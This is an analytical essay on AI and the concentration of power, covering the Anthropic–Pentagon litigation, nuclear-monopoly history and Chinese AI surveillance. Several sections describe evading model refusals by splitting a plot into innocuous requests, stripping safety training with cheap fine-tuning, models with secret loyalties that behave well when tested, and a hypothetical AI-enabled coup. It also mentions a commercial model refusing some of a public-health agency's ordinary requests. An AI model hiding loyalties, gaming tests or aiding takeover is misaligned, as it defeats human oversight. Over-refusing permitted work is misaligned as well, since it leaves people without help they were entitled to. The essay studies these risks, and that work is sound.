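The disagreement over surveillance matters most for the checks on a government. Amodei argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies have bought people's location records from data brokers without a warrant. A few analysts could study only a few people's records, but AI could piece together the movements and friendships of everyone in the country. If that is legal, a promise to use AI only for lawful purposes doesn't prevent it.

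The department objected to giving a private company a veto over military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. This is a serious democratic argument, since nobody elected Amodei, but it supports buying AI from another company more than it supports punishing Anthropic. Hegseth had told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors.

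Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that the military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She found that Anthropic could not access a model once the department had installed it, although the department had claimed that the company might disable or alter Claude during a war. She also noted that the department's negotiator had written "we are very close here" about a new contract the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation.

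Anthropic lost the other case. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the second designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against interfering with the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. In September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what the company does, not why, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The department can keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but the ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government.

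On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

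The California case shows that a judge can still act quickly against a president. Lin issued her first order 27 days after Trump's post. In that time, a measure that doubles every four months would grow by about 17%. Her final ruling took six months, long enough for the same measure to grow 2.8-fold. In the Washington case, which is less encouraging, judges deferred to the executive because the country was at war, and a president who wanted to abuse AI would probably claim an emergency too.

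Neither ruling gives the public much protection from surveillance. Lin protected Anthropic's right to criticise the government and agreed that the department could buy AI from whomever it liked. She didn't have to decide whether mass surveillance with AI would be legal. Anthropic could sue because the government had punished it in public, but someone under secret surveillance might never learn that they had a reason to sue.

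The dispute also shows how little a company can do once it has handed over a model. Anthropic restricted the department's use of Claude only by contract, and couldn't see how the department used it or enforce the restrictions technically. That helped Anthropic in Lin's court, because a company with no access can't sabotage anything, but it also means the restrictions would have worked only if the department had kept its word.

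Competition makes one company's refusal even less effective. If each of five companies independently has an 80% chance of refusing an abusive contract, the chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so a government that needs only one willing supplier would find one about two times in three. Spreading AI among several developers therefore helps a government find one that will do what the others won't, even though it also makes it harder for any developer to dominate.

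### The order against Fable

The export-control order that made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came three months after the designation. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and applied to every foreign national, including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that day.

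Fable 5 was a version of Mythos 5 with more safeguards, and Anthropic had released it to the public that week. The government apparently believed that someone had found a way around the safeguards that limited its use for hacking. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. According to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic continued the product line after the interruption and released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, as 9to5Mac reported in *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model*.

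The order might reassure people who fear diffusion. If a model could help attackers break into hospitals or power stations, a regulator should be able to stop it within hours. But the government didn't have to convince a judge first or give Anthropic specific details of its concern, so even a company with a good case would have to shut down its product before it could contest such an order. The government could also restrict a model to its own officials, giving them the exclusive access that Forethought fears.

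### Whether AI could strengthen the checks

AI might help the people who restrain governments as much as it helps governments. An auditor could use it to read every defence contract instead of a sample. A small newspaper could search a million leaked documents, and a voter could ask what a 900-page bill would change. AI could also help judges with technical questions. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, Lin found that the department's case against Anthropic rested on a basic misunderstanding of how the company's technology works, which Anthropic could have "readily dispelled" if anyone had asked. A good AI adviser might have corrected the mistake quickly.

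AI officials would also be easier to test than human ones. Inspectors could put a copy of a military AI system through a thousand realistic coup simulations to see what it does, which nobody can do with a general. They could also keep a record of every instruction the system received.

These advantages are real, but checks fail mainly for reasons other than slow reading. An AI auditor can't examine a file that the government won't release, and AI can't bring the next election forward. A model with a secret loyalty might also behave well whenever it recognised a test. And if judges and legislators had only last year's model while the president had this year's, the president could gain more from AI than they did. Forethought therefore recommends that companies share their strongest systems with several independent bodies, and that legislatures as well as executives build up their own technical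 staff.

### Models that refuse to help

If copies of a model tend to behave alike, training it to refuse unlawful orders could be a very powerful check. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that describes how the company wants the model to behave. In it, Anthropic compares Claude to the many people whose cooperation a seizure of power has traditionally required, and asks it to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. Helping someone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of a few things Anthropic wants Claude never to do, whatever the instructions.

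A plotter could get around such a refusal in several ways, such as dividing the work so that no single request looked suspicious. One copy of the model might plan a convoy, another might draft an emergency decree and a third might list the home addresses of senior judges, supposedly to protect them. A model would need information about how the requests fitted together to identify the plot.

Someone who controls a model can also retrain it. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed much of an OpenAI model's safety training by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Newer models may be harder to alter, but a chief executive or government that controlled one could spend far more. Anthropic's constitution applies to its general-use models, and the company says some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution.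 A coup would depend most on the systems used by armies and intelligence agencies, and those systems are often specialised.

It can also be hard to tell which side is breaking the law. In September 1993 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, dissolved the parliament. The constitutional court ruled that he had violated the constitution, and the parliament named his vice-president as acting president. Two weeks later, the army shelled the parliament building on Yeltsin's orders. A soldier who wanted to obey the lawful government would have had good reason to refuse the order, but many Western governments supported Yeltsin. An AI system that obeyed the courts in such a case would be a strong check, provided that nobody had packed them.

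Every mistaken refusal also gives officials a reason to demand a model that refuses nothing. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public-health agency, was using an ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but government lawyers repeatedly brought it up in court.

The Washington ruling could make such demands more effective. The majority thought the department reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that this reading turns a law about hostile foreigners into one that could apply to any government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Refusing to help with a coup is different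 from refusing lawful work, but if the department decides which tasks are authorised, a company that trained its military model to refuse a president's illegal orders would risk the same treatment as Anthropic.

### Whether plotters could trust their AI

A plotter who relied on AI would be taking a risk. If the systems refused at the critical moment, he would have no human supporters to fall back on. The systems might also pursue goals that nobody had given them. Forethought agrees that people are less likely to attempt a coup with AI that is obviously unreliable. But AI that only pretends to be obedient wouldn't deter anyone. The coup might succeed, and the AI might then take power from the person who had launched it, which would leave the public no better off.

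Secret loyalties in AI systems could deter a plotter more effectively. A general who wanted to use a company's robots to overthrow the government would have to wonder whether they secretly obeyed the company's chief executive. The chief executive would have to wonder whether they secretly obeyed an engineer. But this suspicion would protect the public only while none of them could check whom the robots obeyed, and a plotter with the best AI would have the best chance of finding out.

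### Safeguards that a leader might remove

Forethought wants AI companies to put rules against helping with coups into their models and government contracts. It also wants independent groups to try to make the models break these rules, and auditors to search the models, training data and code for secret loyalties. The companies' security should be strong enough to stop senior executives from obtaining a model without safeguards. Forethought wants governments to require all this by law and to make sure that no one person can direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

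Auditors would need a lot of access to find a model's hidden loyalty. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only ask the model questions, failed. A company trying to deceive its auditors could work much harder to conceal an objective than the researchers did for this exercise.

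Forethought also recommends that armies buy AI from several companies. How much this helps depends on whether the government needs all of them or only one. Suppose again that each of five companies has an 80% chance of refusing to help with an abuse. If any one of them could supply everything, the government would have a 67% chance of finding a willing partner. If each supplied a part that the others couldn't replace, all five would have to agree, which has a 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, chance of happening. But then any of the five could also paralyse the army in a legitimate war. Few defence ministers would accept that, and Hegseth refused to accept a much weaker restriction from one company.

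Forethought concedes that a leader powerful enough to attempt a coup could first remove many of the safeguards. But it argues that a leader could not remove others alone, such as technical limits on what a model will do for the government. It adds that safeguards that worked efficiently and had wide support would be harder to abolish, and that some leaders might never think of seizing power unless they saw an easy opportunity.

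The dispute with Anthropic casts doubt on the first reply. The department couldn't make the company change its terms, but it could remove the company, which had much the same effect. Technical limits would be harder to evade than contractual ones, but a government could still replace a model that contained them. The point about opportunity seems stronger. A president who had to replace several suppliers, dismiss the auditors and repeal a law would give opponents plenty of warning, and might decide the attempt wasn't worth the trouble.

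Forethought also hopes that powerful people will support limits because they don't know who will end up with the technology. Presidents and executives already know a lot about their own prospects, so this may persuade them less than it should. But an elected leader with two years left in office has a selfish reason to restrict military AI, since an opponent may soon command it. A leader who doesn't expect to leave office has no such reason, so countries are most likely to adopt these limits while their leaders still expect to lose elections.

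## Whether a rival restrains the first holder: the nuclear record

A leader who has escaped every check at home might still have to fear other countries. The closest historical test is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. In that time the United States destroyed two Japanese cities and offered to give up its bombs on certain conditions. It didn't attack the Soviet Union, although some prominent people thought it should. This record can support both those who would trust a democracy with a monopoly and those who would rather it had a rival.

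### Hiroshima and Nagasaki

America dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki three days later. Estimates of how many people the bombs had killed by the end of the year range from about 110,000 to 210,000. Most of the dead were civilians.

Basu, writing in Mint in September 2026, points out that only the United States has used atomic bombs in war, and that it did so while it had a monopoly. He argues that restraint took hold only after the Soviet Union and a few other countries had acquired the bomb, and that the same may be true of AI.

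Basu is right about the bombings, but the restraint began earlier than he suggests. On 10 August, when a third bomb was about a week from being ready, President Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped further atomic attacks. His commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible. The monopoly lasted four more years without another atomic attack.

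Truman might not have bombed Hiroshima if Japan could have bombed San Francisco in return. Defenders of a democratic monopoly answer that the bombings came at the end of a total war, in which both sides had already killed civilians on a vast scale. This is true but only partly reassuring, because a future monopolist might also be fighting a desperate war.

Stalin took the bombings as an act against the Soviet Union, even though America wasn't fighting it, and that August he ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. The historian Gar Alperovitz argued that Truman used the bomb partly to intimidate Moscow. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* considers this thesis overstated but accepts that intimidation was one real motive.

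### The offer to give up the bomb

Henry Stimson, the American war secretary, soon concluded that keeping the technology secret and using it to pressure Moscow was bound to fail. He feared "a secret armament race of a rather desperate character", according to Omnilogy's *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (2020).

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for controlling atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage all uranium mines and all plants that could make material for bombs. Its inspectors could enter any country, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once these controls were working.

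The Soviet Union instead wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs first and settle the controls afterwards. That December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

Each side wanted the other to take the risk first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop its own project while America still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, America would have disarmed without knowing whether anyone else was building a bomb. Even if both had kept their word, American scientists would have known how to build a bomb and Soviet scientists wouldn't. Stalin might have refused any terms, but even a more trusting leader would have had reason to hesitate. Rivals would have the same reason to hesitate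 if an AI monopolist promised to share its power once the world was safe.

### The temptation to strike first

A monopolist that expects to lose its monopoly has a reason to use it soon. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) describes how widely this idea spread among American officers. In December 1947, the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll reported that offensive measures would generally be the only effective defence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that Truman should consider a policy of striking first to prevent a Soviet attack.

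Preventive war never became official policy. In 1950 the head of the Air Force removed General Orvil Anderson from command of the Air War College for recommending it to an interviewer. Truman wrote in his memoirs that war doesn't prevent anything "except peace". Gentile thinks Truman was reading later ideas about deterrence back into those years, when American planners were mainly thinking about how to win a war.

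Calls for preventive war continued after the Soviet test. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that America should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Time's *Background For War* (1950) summarised the argument that America should act at once because its effective superiority in atomic weapons would "never be greater than at present".

Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later helped lead the campaign against nuclear weapons, favoured using the monopoly. Soon after the war he proposed a confederation under American leadership. He thought that war would be justified if the Soviet Union refused to join after time to reflect, and that "a casus belli would not be difficult to find".

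Blitz (2002), in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, argues that Russell wanted to threaten war in the hope of avoiding it, since the Soviet Union could have escaped attack by accepting international control of atomic energy. Blitz contrasts this with a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" The distinction is fair, but whoever makes a threat must fight or back down if the other side refuses. Russell himself stopped insisting on the difference. When a BBC interviewer asked him in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, he said it was "entirely true", according to The Spectator (1996).

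Russell's argument for threatening war depended on how likely he thought a later war was. Suppose a war after the Soviet Union had the bomb would be ten times as destructive as a war before. Russell once put the odds of war at six to four, or 60%. At those odds, the expected destruction from waiting would equal that of six early wars, while a threat would lead to at most one, even if the Soviet Union was certain to refuse. If the chance of a later war was only 5%, the expected destruction from waiting would be half that of an early war, and the threat would make sense only if it had a better than even chance of working.

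In 1948 Russell considered lasting coexistence between the two blocs unlikely, and a Soviet return to capitalism highly unlikely. Blitz points out that both happened. One outcome can't prove that Russell's odds were wrong, but it's a good reason to distrust anyone who would start a war now because they are confident that one is coming.

### Why America didn't attack

The simplest explanation for American restraint is that America had very few bombs. Its arsenal stayed tiny until 1948, according to both the U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* and *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table from the Indian disarmament group CNDP. The CNDP table, which also covers Soviet weapons, gives higher totals for the American arsenal.

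| Year | American weapons (Department of Energy) | American weapons (CNDP) | Soviet weapons (CNDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 5 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 1,436 | 120 |

Very few people knew these numbers at the time. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) describes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon, who had written the law that put the weapons under civilian control, asked whether America had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. He said that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others could answer. Without knowing how many bombs the country had, voters could hardly judge how their government was using its monopoly.

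Even with its 1949 arsenal, America might not have won a war against the Soviet Union. That year the Harmon Report, a study for the Joint Chiefs, estimated that dropping atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30–40% of Soviet industry and kill up to 2.7 million people, but might make the survivors more determined to fight. The Soviet Union had just lost about ten times that many people in the war against Germany without surrendering. Gentile adds that American planners expected the Soviet army to overrun much of Western Europe.

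America therefore had a monopoly on the bomb but not on power, since the Soviet army could still do terrible harm to America's allies. This weakens both readings of the period. Basu treats the Soviet bomb as the start of restraint, but the Soviet army had already given America a reason for restraint. America's decision not to attack is also weaker evidence of democratic virtue if an attack would probably have led to a long war in Europe.

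A shortage of bombs can't explain why America used none in Korea, however. It fought China there for more than two and a half years from late 1950, and by 1953 it had over a thousand bombs while China had none. Fear of the Soviet Union, China's ally, may have been one reason. War-weariness had made Americans demand rapid demobilisation after 1945, and it probably made a preventive war in the late 1940s less likely. But it didn't stop them from going to war in Korea less than a year after their monopoly ended.

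In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that people gradually came to regard nuclear weapons as morally unacceptable in a way that even very destructive bombing raids weren't, and that this constrained leaders who might otherwise have used them. The taboo explains little about the monopoly years, when American war plans assumed early atomic bombing. It better explains restraint in later wars against enemies that couldn't retaliate. When Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, it had neither a bomb nor an ally likely to use one on its behalf, yet Britain fought without nuclear weapons. A nuclear rival can't explain that choice, but Britain's strong conventional forces and fear of international outrage may have contributed to it along with the taboo.

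### What nuclear threats achieve

A monopolist might get its way through threats alone, without dropping any bombs. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) tested this in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book on nuclear coercion, using 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001. In each, at least one country demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. A threat counted as a success if the target met every demand and the challenger didn't have to use force.

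Countries with nuclear weapons succeeded in 20% of their coercive threats, and countries without them in 32%. When the challenger had nuclear weapons and its target didn't, the success rate was 16%, compared with 33% in other cases. Sechser and Fuhrmann still found no advantage for nuclear-armed challengers after accounting for the stakes, conventional strength and other differences.

They argue that threats usually aim to get something intact, such as territory or hostages, and nuclear weapons are bad at that. America couldn't free its diplomats in Tehran by destroying the city. A nuclear attack would also severely damage the attacker's diplomatic relations, and the country making the threat rarely cares enough about the issue for the threat to be believable.

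Success rates can mislead, though, because strong states may demand more. A post on Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, gives a hypothetical example in which strong states demand 90% of what is in dispute and weak states demand 30%. If both groups get their way half the time, their success rates are identical, but the strong states gain 45% on average and the weak ones 15%.

Most of the threats by nuclear states in the data also had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, looked for demands that a country had backed with an open or implied nuclear threat, and found only ten since 1945. They consider three of the ten plausible successes:

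- **Japan, 1945.** America threatened more atomic attacks after Hiroshima, and Japan surrendered.
- **Cuba, 1962.** America raised its nuclear alert level, and the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles, although it also won concessions.
- **China, 1969.** The Soviet Union asked other governments how they would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear sites, and China returned to talks about their border.

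Downes and Glaser think a large nuclear advantage helps most when the threat comes as a surprise. A country that knows its opponent's strength can give in before a crisis becomes nuclear, so the countries that haven't given in by then tend to be determined. Japan had no such chance, because it learned of the bomb when Hiroshima was destroyed. By their classification, two of the four threats that involved surprise succeeded (counting Cuba, which was partly a surprise), against one of the other six. Ten cases are too few to prove much, but they suggest that a secret monopoly could be a better tool of coercion than a known one.

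### Rivals after 1949

Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and none has used them in war since 1945. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan disagreed about whether this record is reassuring.

Waltz thought the gradual spread of the bomb could make the world safer. A leader can hope to win an ordinary war with acceptable losses, but even a small chance of losing several cities is a strong reason not to attack a nuclear state. That state can have fewer weapons than its attacker, as long as enough of them would survive a first strike to hit back. On this view, deterrence doesn't require leaders to be kind or especially wise, as long as they want to keep their countries and their power.

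Sagan replied that organisations, rather than perfectly rational leaders, manage nuclear weapons. Military officers tend to favour preventive war, and may neglect the measures that would let their weapons survive an attack. Complicated warning systems fail in ways nobody foresaw. The American officers Gentile describes fit Sagan's argument, since elected civilians had to restrain them. A new nuclear state under military rule might have no civilians to restrain its officers.

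A false alarm in 1983 shows what Sagan feared. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow when a satellite warning system indicated that America had launched one missile, then four more. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and relations with America were terrible. Petrov had to tell his superiors within minutes whether the attack was real.

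He reported a malfunction. A real American attack would probably have involved hundreds of missiles, not five, and he knew the system was new and unreliable. Ground radar could have confirmed the launches, but only later, with much less time left to respond. No missiles arrived. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

Petrov couldn't have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation even if he had reported an attack. Supporters of Waltz can therefore argue that there were other safeguards and that everyone involved had an overwhelming reason to be cautious. But the danger existed only because there were two nuclear powers. A monopolist might still misuse its missiles, but not because it mistook sunlight for a rival's nuclear attack.

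More holders also create more chances for such a mistake. If two hostile nuclear states have a 0.1% chance each year of starting a war by accident, the chance over 50 years is about 5%. With ten such pairs, it is about 39%. Waltz and Sagan could both be right, because deterrence works against deliberate attacks but not against accidental wars.

Deterrence between states also does nothing for people oppressed by their own government. When Soviet tanks crushed an uprising in Hungary in 1956, America had roughly nine times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, but it didn't intervene, largely because it feared a wider war. The Soviet bomb may have restrained America abroad, but it also helped protect Soviet rule from outside intervention.

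### Why AI may be different

Nuclear bombs are hard to build, but a trained AI model can be copied in hours if someone steals it or its developer releases it. An AI monopoly could therefore be shorter than America's four-year nuclear monopoly, and some of the new holders might be small groups with enough chips to run the model. Waltz's argument that the threat of retaliation restrains nuclear states applies poorly to groups such as terrorist cells, because they have no cities to retaliate against.

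If nobody can copy the leader's system, the danger is instead that no rival can restrain the leader. By CNDP's count, America had 235 bombs for every Soviet one in 1949 and only 12 in 1953. The Soviet Union was still far behind, but it didn't need to catch up, since a few dozen bombs were enough to make attacking it frightening. Bombs can't be used to design better bombs, but AI may help design better AI. If an AI lead grows this way, a follower might never become able to defend itself.

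Nuclear weapons are also poor tools for ruling people. A government can't use them to find dissidents, guard a factory or occupy a city it wants to keep. Sechser and Fuhrmann attribute the failure of nuclear threats largely to such limits. AI surveillance and autonomous drones could do all three tasks, so the weak coercive record of nuclear monopolists gives little reason to expect the same of an AI monopolist.

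Nobody could threaten America with nuclear weapons in 1945, but an AI leader would face countries that already have them. Amodei doubts that this would be enough to restrain it. He suggests that powerful AI might find and destroy nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or hack the satellites that detect launches. It might also take over a country through propaganda and surveillance, without any clear moment at which a nuclear response would make sense. Even if a country could still launch its weapons, an attacker with a drone swarm might bet that the victim wouldn't start a nuclear war to stop the attack.

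Nobody knows whether AI could do these things, and Amodei concedes that the deterrent may survive. Destroying the weapons would be very hard, because there are so many of them. The American stockpile contained 3,748 warheads in September 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024), so even an attack that eliminated 99% of them would leave about 37. But an attacker that disabled the command system could make all the warheads useless at once. Amodei's point that there may be no clear moment of attack seems stronger, because it doesn't require any technical breakthrough against submarines. A government would know if it had been hit by a nuclear weapon, but it might lose control of its country without being sure that anyone had attacked it.

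Hidden use would also make it harder for a taboo to develop. Amodei wants governments to treat the worst uses of AI, such as mass surveillance and propaganda, as crimes against humanity. The nuclear taboo grew after the world had seen photographs of Hiroshima, but people under AI surveillance might have no comparable evidence to show.

Uncertainty about deterrence is dangerous in itself. A nuclear state that saw a rival pulling ahead in AI might fear that its own weapons would soon be useless, and threaten war while they still worked. Russell made that argument for the country in the lead, but a country falling behind would be at least as tempted by it.

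## Which actors would abuse the power most

The danger of a country or company pulling ahead in AI depends on what it would do with its lead. People disagree about which actor to fear most partly because some ask who would behave worst with a monopoly, while others ask who is most likely to both get one and abuse it.

Suppose one government has a 2% chance of gaining decisive power and a 95% chance of abusing it if it does, while another has a 40% chance of gaining it and a 10% chance of abusing it. The second government is the bigger risk, because its overall chance of gaining and abusing the power is 4%, compared with 1.9% for the first, even though the first would be a far worse holder. North Korea's government might be the worst possible holder, but it ranks low on most lists because, as Amodei points out, it has no significant AI industry.

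### Five criteria

Five criteria help in judging an actor:

- **Access:** how close it is to having the best AI, and enough chips to run it.
- **Means of coercion:** whether it has police, soldiers or other ways to make people obey.
- **Motive:** what it would gain from abuse.
- **Checks:** who could stop or punish it.
- **Past conduct:** what it did with the power it had before.

Access and means of coercion determine whether an actor could abuse the technology on a large scale. The actor's motives, the checks on its power and its past conduct help predict whether it would. It also matters who the victims would be, because a government can treat its own people well and foreigners terribly, or the reverse.

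Past conduct is the easiest criterion to misuse. Old states have had centuries to commit crimes, while OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so the companies' records are weaker evidence of how they would use power. A weak actor may also have behaved well only because it lacked the power to do otherwise.

These criteria suit actors who want to rule. Lone attackers who only want to destroy need no police or soldiers, so Amodei treats them separately. Seizing power takes enough strength to overcome everyone else, so the main risk of it comes from the strongest actors, whereas any of many weak actors can cause destruction.

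### Amodei's ranking

Amodei published a ranking in his essay of 26 January 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) picked out his blunt remark that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". He says he worries about actors with the most access to AI, the most political power to begin with, or a history of repression. In order of severity, he lists:

1. **The Chinese Communist Party.** China is second to America in AI and the country most likely to overtake it. It is an autocracy, and it already uses AI surveillance, including against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the north-western region of Xinjiang.
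2. **Democracies that are competitive in AI.** They have laws that stop the army and the intelligence agencies from turning on citizens, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might get round these laws. Amodei adds that some democracies' safeguards are already eroding.
3. **Non-democratic countries with large data centres.** They don't develop leading models, but they could seize the data centres on their territory and run other people's models there.
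4. **AI companies.** They have the models, the expertise and daily contact with up to hundreds of millions of users, but not a state's legitimacy or infrastructure.

Amodei ranks these actors by the risk they pose. He plainly doesn't think the American government is crueller than the autocracies in third place. He puts democracies higher because they have much more AI, and he still wants to arm them with it. Anthropic reasons the same way in a 2026 policy paper on AI leadership, which says it focuses on the Chinese Communist Party as the regime most able to use advanced AI to cement authoritarian rule.

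But China's access is uneven. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports an estimate cited in Anthropic's paper that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, would reach only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese models are much closer to the American ones than one would expect from that gap. Anthropic attributes this partly to smuggled chips and to American chips that Chinese companies use through data centres abroad.

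### Ranking positions instead of regimes

Forethought gives a different list of the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup: leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. It says its account of the risk applies to both democracies and autocracies.

One hypothetical scenario shows why an actor's position matters. In 2030 the American government merges the country's leading AI work into a single project and appoints Dr Nathan Reeves to run it. Fearing that the Pentagon will turn the technology into a weapon, he secretly makes all the project's future systems loyal to himself. When the president later tries to escalate a conflict abroad, robots surround the White House and Reeves declares himself head of state.

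On Amodei's list, Reeves's project would count as a democracy with a strong lead. Reeves never belonged to a hostile regime, and he seems to have believed he was preventing a misuse of AI. A ranking of regimes treats America as one actor and so misses the official who turns on his own government. Amodei shares this worry, since he fears there will be too few "fingers on the button" of a drone army.

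Forethought's list has the opposite gap. A ruler who already controls the army, the courts and the press can abuse AI without a coup, for example by ordering more surveillance. The main danger shifts from coups to entrenchment when no checks on power remain.

According to Forethought, the country still matters in one way, because a coup in whichever country leads in AI, currently America and possibly later China, could give the coup's leaders effective control over the rest of the world.

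### What Chinese police gain from facial recognition

There is good statistical evidence that Chinese officials buy AI to control protest, and reasonable evidence that it works. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They matched these with almost three million government contracts to see when local police and other security agencies bought from any of 7,837 facial-recognition firms.

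Security agencies bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest rose in their prefecture (a district smaller than a province). A one-standard-deviation rise in unrest was followed by an increase in purchases of about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly beforehand, so the agencies seem to have been reacting to unrest rather than expecting it.

However, a booming city might have both more protests and a richer police force. Beraja and colleagues therefore made a second estimate using only the unrest they could predict from local weather, such as thunder on a day when people were protesting elsewhere in China. Weather affects whether a crowd gathers but is otherwise unlikely to affect police purchases three months later. This method gave a larger estimated effect, of 0.35 to 0.38.

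Showing that the AI worked was harder. Police buy more of it where they expect trouble, so comparing unrest in places with more and less AI would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues instead compared how much the same favourable weather raised unrest in each kind of place. An increase of one standard deviation in police AI reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter. A similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by at least half, although cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, didn't reduce the weather's effect, which suggests that the reduction came from policing rather than from modern local government in general.

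The estimate of a quarter is not very precise, and in the simplest version of the calculation it passes only a lenient statistical test. The counts of unrest come from news reports, so the study exaggerates the technology's effect if police who buy AI also get better at keeping protests out of the news. Beraja and colleagues think this is unlikely, because Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest. They don't claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

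Police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks, so AI was already slightly reducing the number of people a government needs for repression. Firms that won their first security contract after a period of unrest produced about 49% more software within two years, including commercial products, and became about three times as likely to start exporting. Spending on repression therefore helped pay for better AI, so a government that wants to abuse the technology can improve its own access to it.

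### Xinjiang

The clearest case of a government using AI against a whole population is in Xinjiang, where about 12 million Uyghurs live. From about 2016, the police there built the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined records from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits and flagged people for investigation. Human Rights Watch obtained the officers' phone app and reverse-engineered it for a 2019 report, *China's Algorithms of Repression*. The app directed officers' attention to people who used too much electricity, avoided their neighbours or often left home by the back door.

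According to a police bulletin leaked to journalists in 2019, the platform listed 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious during one week in June 2017. Officers sent 15,683 of them, or 64%, to what the government called education and training, and detained another 706 on criminal charges. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. China says that the camps were vocational schools and that it was fighting terrorism. Terrorist attacks had occurred, but they can't justify locking up thousands of people in a week because a computer had listed them.

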